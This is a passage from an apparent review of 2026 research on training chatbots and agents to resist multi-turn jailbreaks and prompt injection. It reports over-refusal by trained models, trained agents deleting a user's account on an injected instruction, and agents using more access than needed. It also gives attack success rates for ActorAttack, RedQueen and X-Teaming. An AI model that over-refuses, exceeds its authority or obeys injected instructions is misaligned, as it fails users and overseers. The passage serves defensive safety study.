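Llama-2-7B improved similarly. MTSA's attacker succeeded in 50.5% of cases before training and 24.0% afterwards, compared with 36.5% for MART. MTSA has an advantage in the first row of the table because its chatbot had practiced against earlier versions of the same attacker. But the trained Zephyr model also became more resistant to two attack methods from other researchers, with ActorAttack's success rate falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%.

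MTSA and MART use different attackers, data and losses, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the benefit came from scoring the end of the dialogue. Guo and colleagues also report higher win rates for safety and helpfulness with MTSA than with imitation, DPO or IPO (a variant of DPO), but this too compares complete training methods. A cleaner test would keep the attacker and the loss fixed and change only whether a reply's score covers the rest of the dialogue.

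By the paper's estimate, MTSA used 2,158 tokens, 1,176 for training and 982 for generating new continuations, compared with 1,792 for training only on the last turn. This is an increase of 20%. The paper gives 17%, which is the difference as a share of the larger number. Its figures for excessive refusals also conflict. The main table shows the rate at which Zephyr wrongly refuses safe requests falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, but the text reports an increase of 5.62%.

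### TRACE: single replies against long attacks

If training on single replies already protects a chatbot in long dialogues, there is less reason to collect preferences on branches. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 training pairs, each containing a safe and a rejected answer to a harmful request. The training data contained no multi-turn dialogues.

TRACE still assigns credit over time, but within a single answer. Its developers compare the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse they have removed. For each token $y_j$ of the safe answer, they calculate how much more likely the original model is to write it, then add a discounted share of the values that follow:

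$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\text{no refusal}}(y_j), \qquad G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

Suppose the answer begins "I cannot help" and the three words have $r$ values of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their $G$ values are 0.725, 1.05 and 0.1. The word "I" gets much more weight than its own $r$ value would give it, because it begins a refusal. For rejected answers, training lowers the probability of selected tokens and their likely substitutes. A further penalty limits damage to the model's other abilities.

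The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across seven multi-turn attack tests. All the other methods, including DPO, trained on the same 400 pairs.

| Model | Untrained | Best other method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 53.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | – | 42.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 54.7 | 34.4 |

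One entry is missing because the paper gives identical results for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B in all seven tests, which is almost certainly a copying error. For the other four models, TRACE reduced the average success rate by 27% to 57%.

Including credit from later tokens lowered the attack success rate. With $\lambda = 0$, which uses only each token's own value, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 43.6% of cases instead of 27.1%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the rate was 40.3%, so giving later tokens more weight wasn't always better.

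TRACE and MTSA both tested models against ActorAttack. In TRACE, training on single replies reduced the attack's success by 62% to 81% on the three smaller models, while MTSA's training on dialogues reduced it by 71% on Zephyr. The comparison is rough because the models and test procedures differ, but it doesn't suggest that training on branches is necessary to resist this kind of attack. TRACE didn't test training on dialogues or branches, so we don't know whether adding them would have helped further.

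Li and colleagues also derive a condition under which training on single replies carries over to dialogues. The expected number of unsafe replies in a dialogue satisfies

$$\text{risk} \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right]B + L$$

Here $B$ is the total probability that the original model would give to unsafe tokens in the dialogues the trained model gets into, and $\rho$ is the share of it in situations that match a training example with the same harmful intent. Training makes unsafe tokens at least $e^{\Delta}$ times less likely in those examples, and $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between example and dialogue. $L$ is any increase in the probability of unsafe tokens elsewhere.

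For example, suppose training makes unsafe tokens ten times less likely, and the mismatch can change their probability by a factor of 1.5 for each of the two models. If 80% of the unsafe probability is in situations that match a training example, the bound is 38% of $B$, plus $L$. If only 20% is, the 38% rises to 84.5%. Since $B$ refers to the trained model's dialogues, even a low bound doesn't prove that training made the model safer.

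The formula also shows why we can learn little from TRACE about harmful commitments by agents. A harmless-looking early step contains no unsafe tokens, so the condition gives no reason to expect training to change it. This may not matter much in a chat, where the harm is in the text of the answer and the model can still refuse at the last turn. But an agent that refuses late may already have changed a database or sent an email.

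Training also raised the share of safe requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused in one test from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting lowered this to 12.2%, and attacks then succeeded in 31.3% of cases. X-Teaming, which uses several models to plan an attack, still succeeded in 54% of cases on average after training and in 77% against Qwen-3.5-9B.

### Should the model be trusted with the decision?

All of this training is meant to make the model choose better. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that the model is the wrong place to prevent harmful actions. A model can learn to recognize and withhold an insulting text because the harm is in the content, but whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user authorized and who gave the instruction. Li and Zhao argue that this information isn't in the text the model reads, so training can't teach the model to act on it.

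They define a good action as one that accomplishes what the user wants, stays within the authority the user granted, and doesn't follow an attacker's instructions. Tests that only count refusals don't measure whether an agent stays within its authority, because an agent can complete a harmless task while using far more access than it needs.

The proposed solution is *least privilege*, an old principle of computer security under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The agent proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against a list of permissions. That program then allows the action, narrows it or refers it to a person.

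Li and Zhao draw on three lines of evidence:

- **Models that learn to reject injected instructions pick up superficial cues.** Adding a single word associated with attacks raised the rate of false refusals by up to 50%.
- **The same training can ruin agents.** Trained agents failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. In one group of attacks, a hidden instruction asked the agent to demonstrate a deletion feature on a real user's account. The original model refused, while the trained model deleted the account in 78% of cases.
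- **Leading models use too much authority even without an attacker.** In one set of tests, agents stayed within the least access necessary from start to finish in fewer than 15% of requests. Tools with broad access often need fewer details, such as the name of a folder, which makes them the easier choice.

The second line of evidence is striking but narrow. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested three defenses on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also reports timeout rates of up to 99% in trained agents, and it attributes the failures to training that optimizes for refusals in a single turn. These results are a serious warning about turn-level training on refusals, but they don't show that training on whole runs or branches would fail the same way. MOSAIC trained on whole runs, and two of its three models completed more harmless tasks afterwards. But Phi-4's results support one of Li and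 Zhao's claims, because a method meant to improve safety made that model easier to attack.

The theoretical argument is also too strong. A company can write an agent's permissions into its instructions, and the agent can ask when they are unclear. The model then has the information in its text and can learn to use it. It may still make mistakes or accept a forged permission, which is a good reason to add an external check but doesn't make training useless.

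If a permission system blocked all access to the live database, the database agent would always work on a copy, and the rate of data loss would fall from 22.5% to 5% without any training. The rule would work just as well for rare harms, where a trainer might need tens of thousands of pairs to detect a difference between branches.

But someone has to think of the rule first. If the company has authorized the agent to edit the live database, a permission check wouldn't block the agent from opening it. Many harmful commitments are probably like this, permitted choices that turn out to be unnecessarily risky. Even if nobody used branch comparisons for training, they could show a company which permissions cause the most harm. Li and Zhao acknowledge open questions about how to specify authority for open-ended tasks, how to pass it on to other agents, and how many legitimate actions a system would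 wrongly block.

Training alone hasn't solved the problem either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly reduce the risk. The studies it reviews used different agents, attacks and criteria for success.

The two approaches can also work together. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's completed runs to revise a safety prompt and a library of written procedures, one part at a time. It keeps only revisions that improve results on the same tasks without making safety or usefulness worse. It then trains the model to use this material, with rewards for whole runs. On AgentHarm, the harm score of Qwen3.5-4B fell from 56.5 to 12.3 on a scale of 100, and its refusal rate rose from 29% to 84%. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 2.4% to 0.8%, and the agent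 completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks.

The prompt and procedures are outside the model's weights, so people can inspect and reverse each change. But they are still text, which the model may not follow. Mao and colleagues left the agent's tools unchanged, so their experiment doesn't test the kind of enforcement that Li and Zhao propose.
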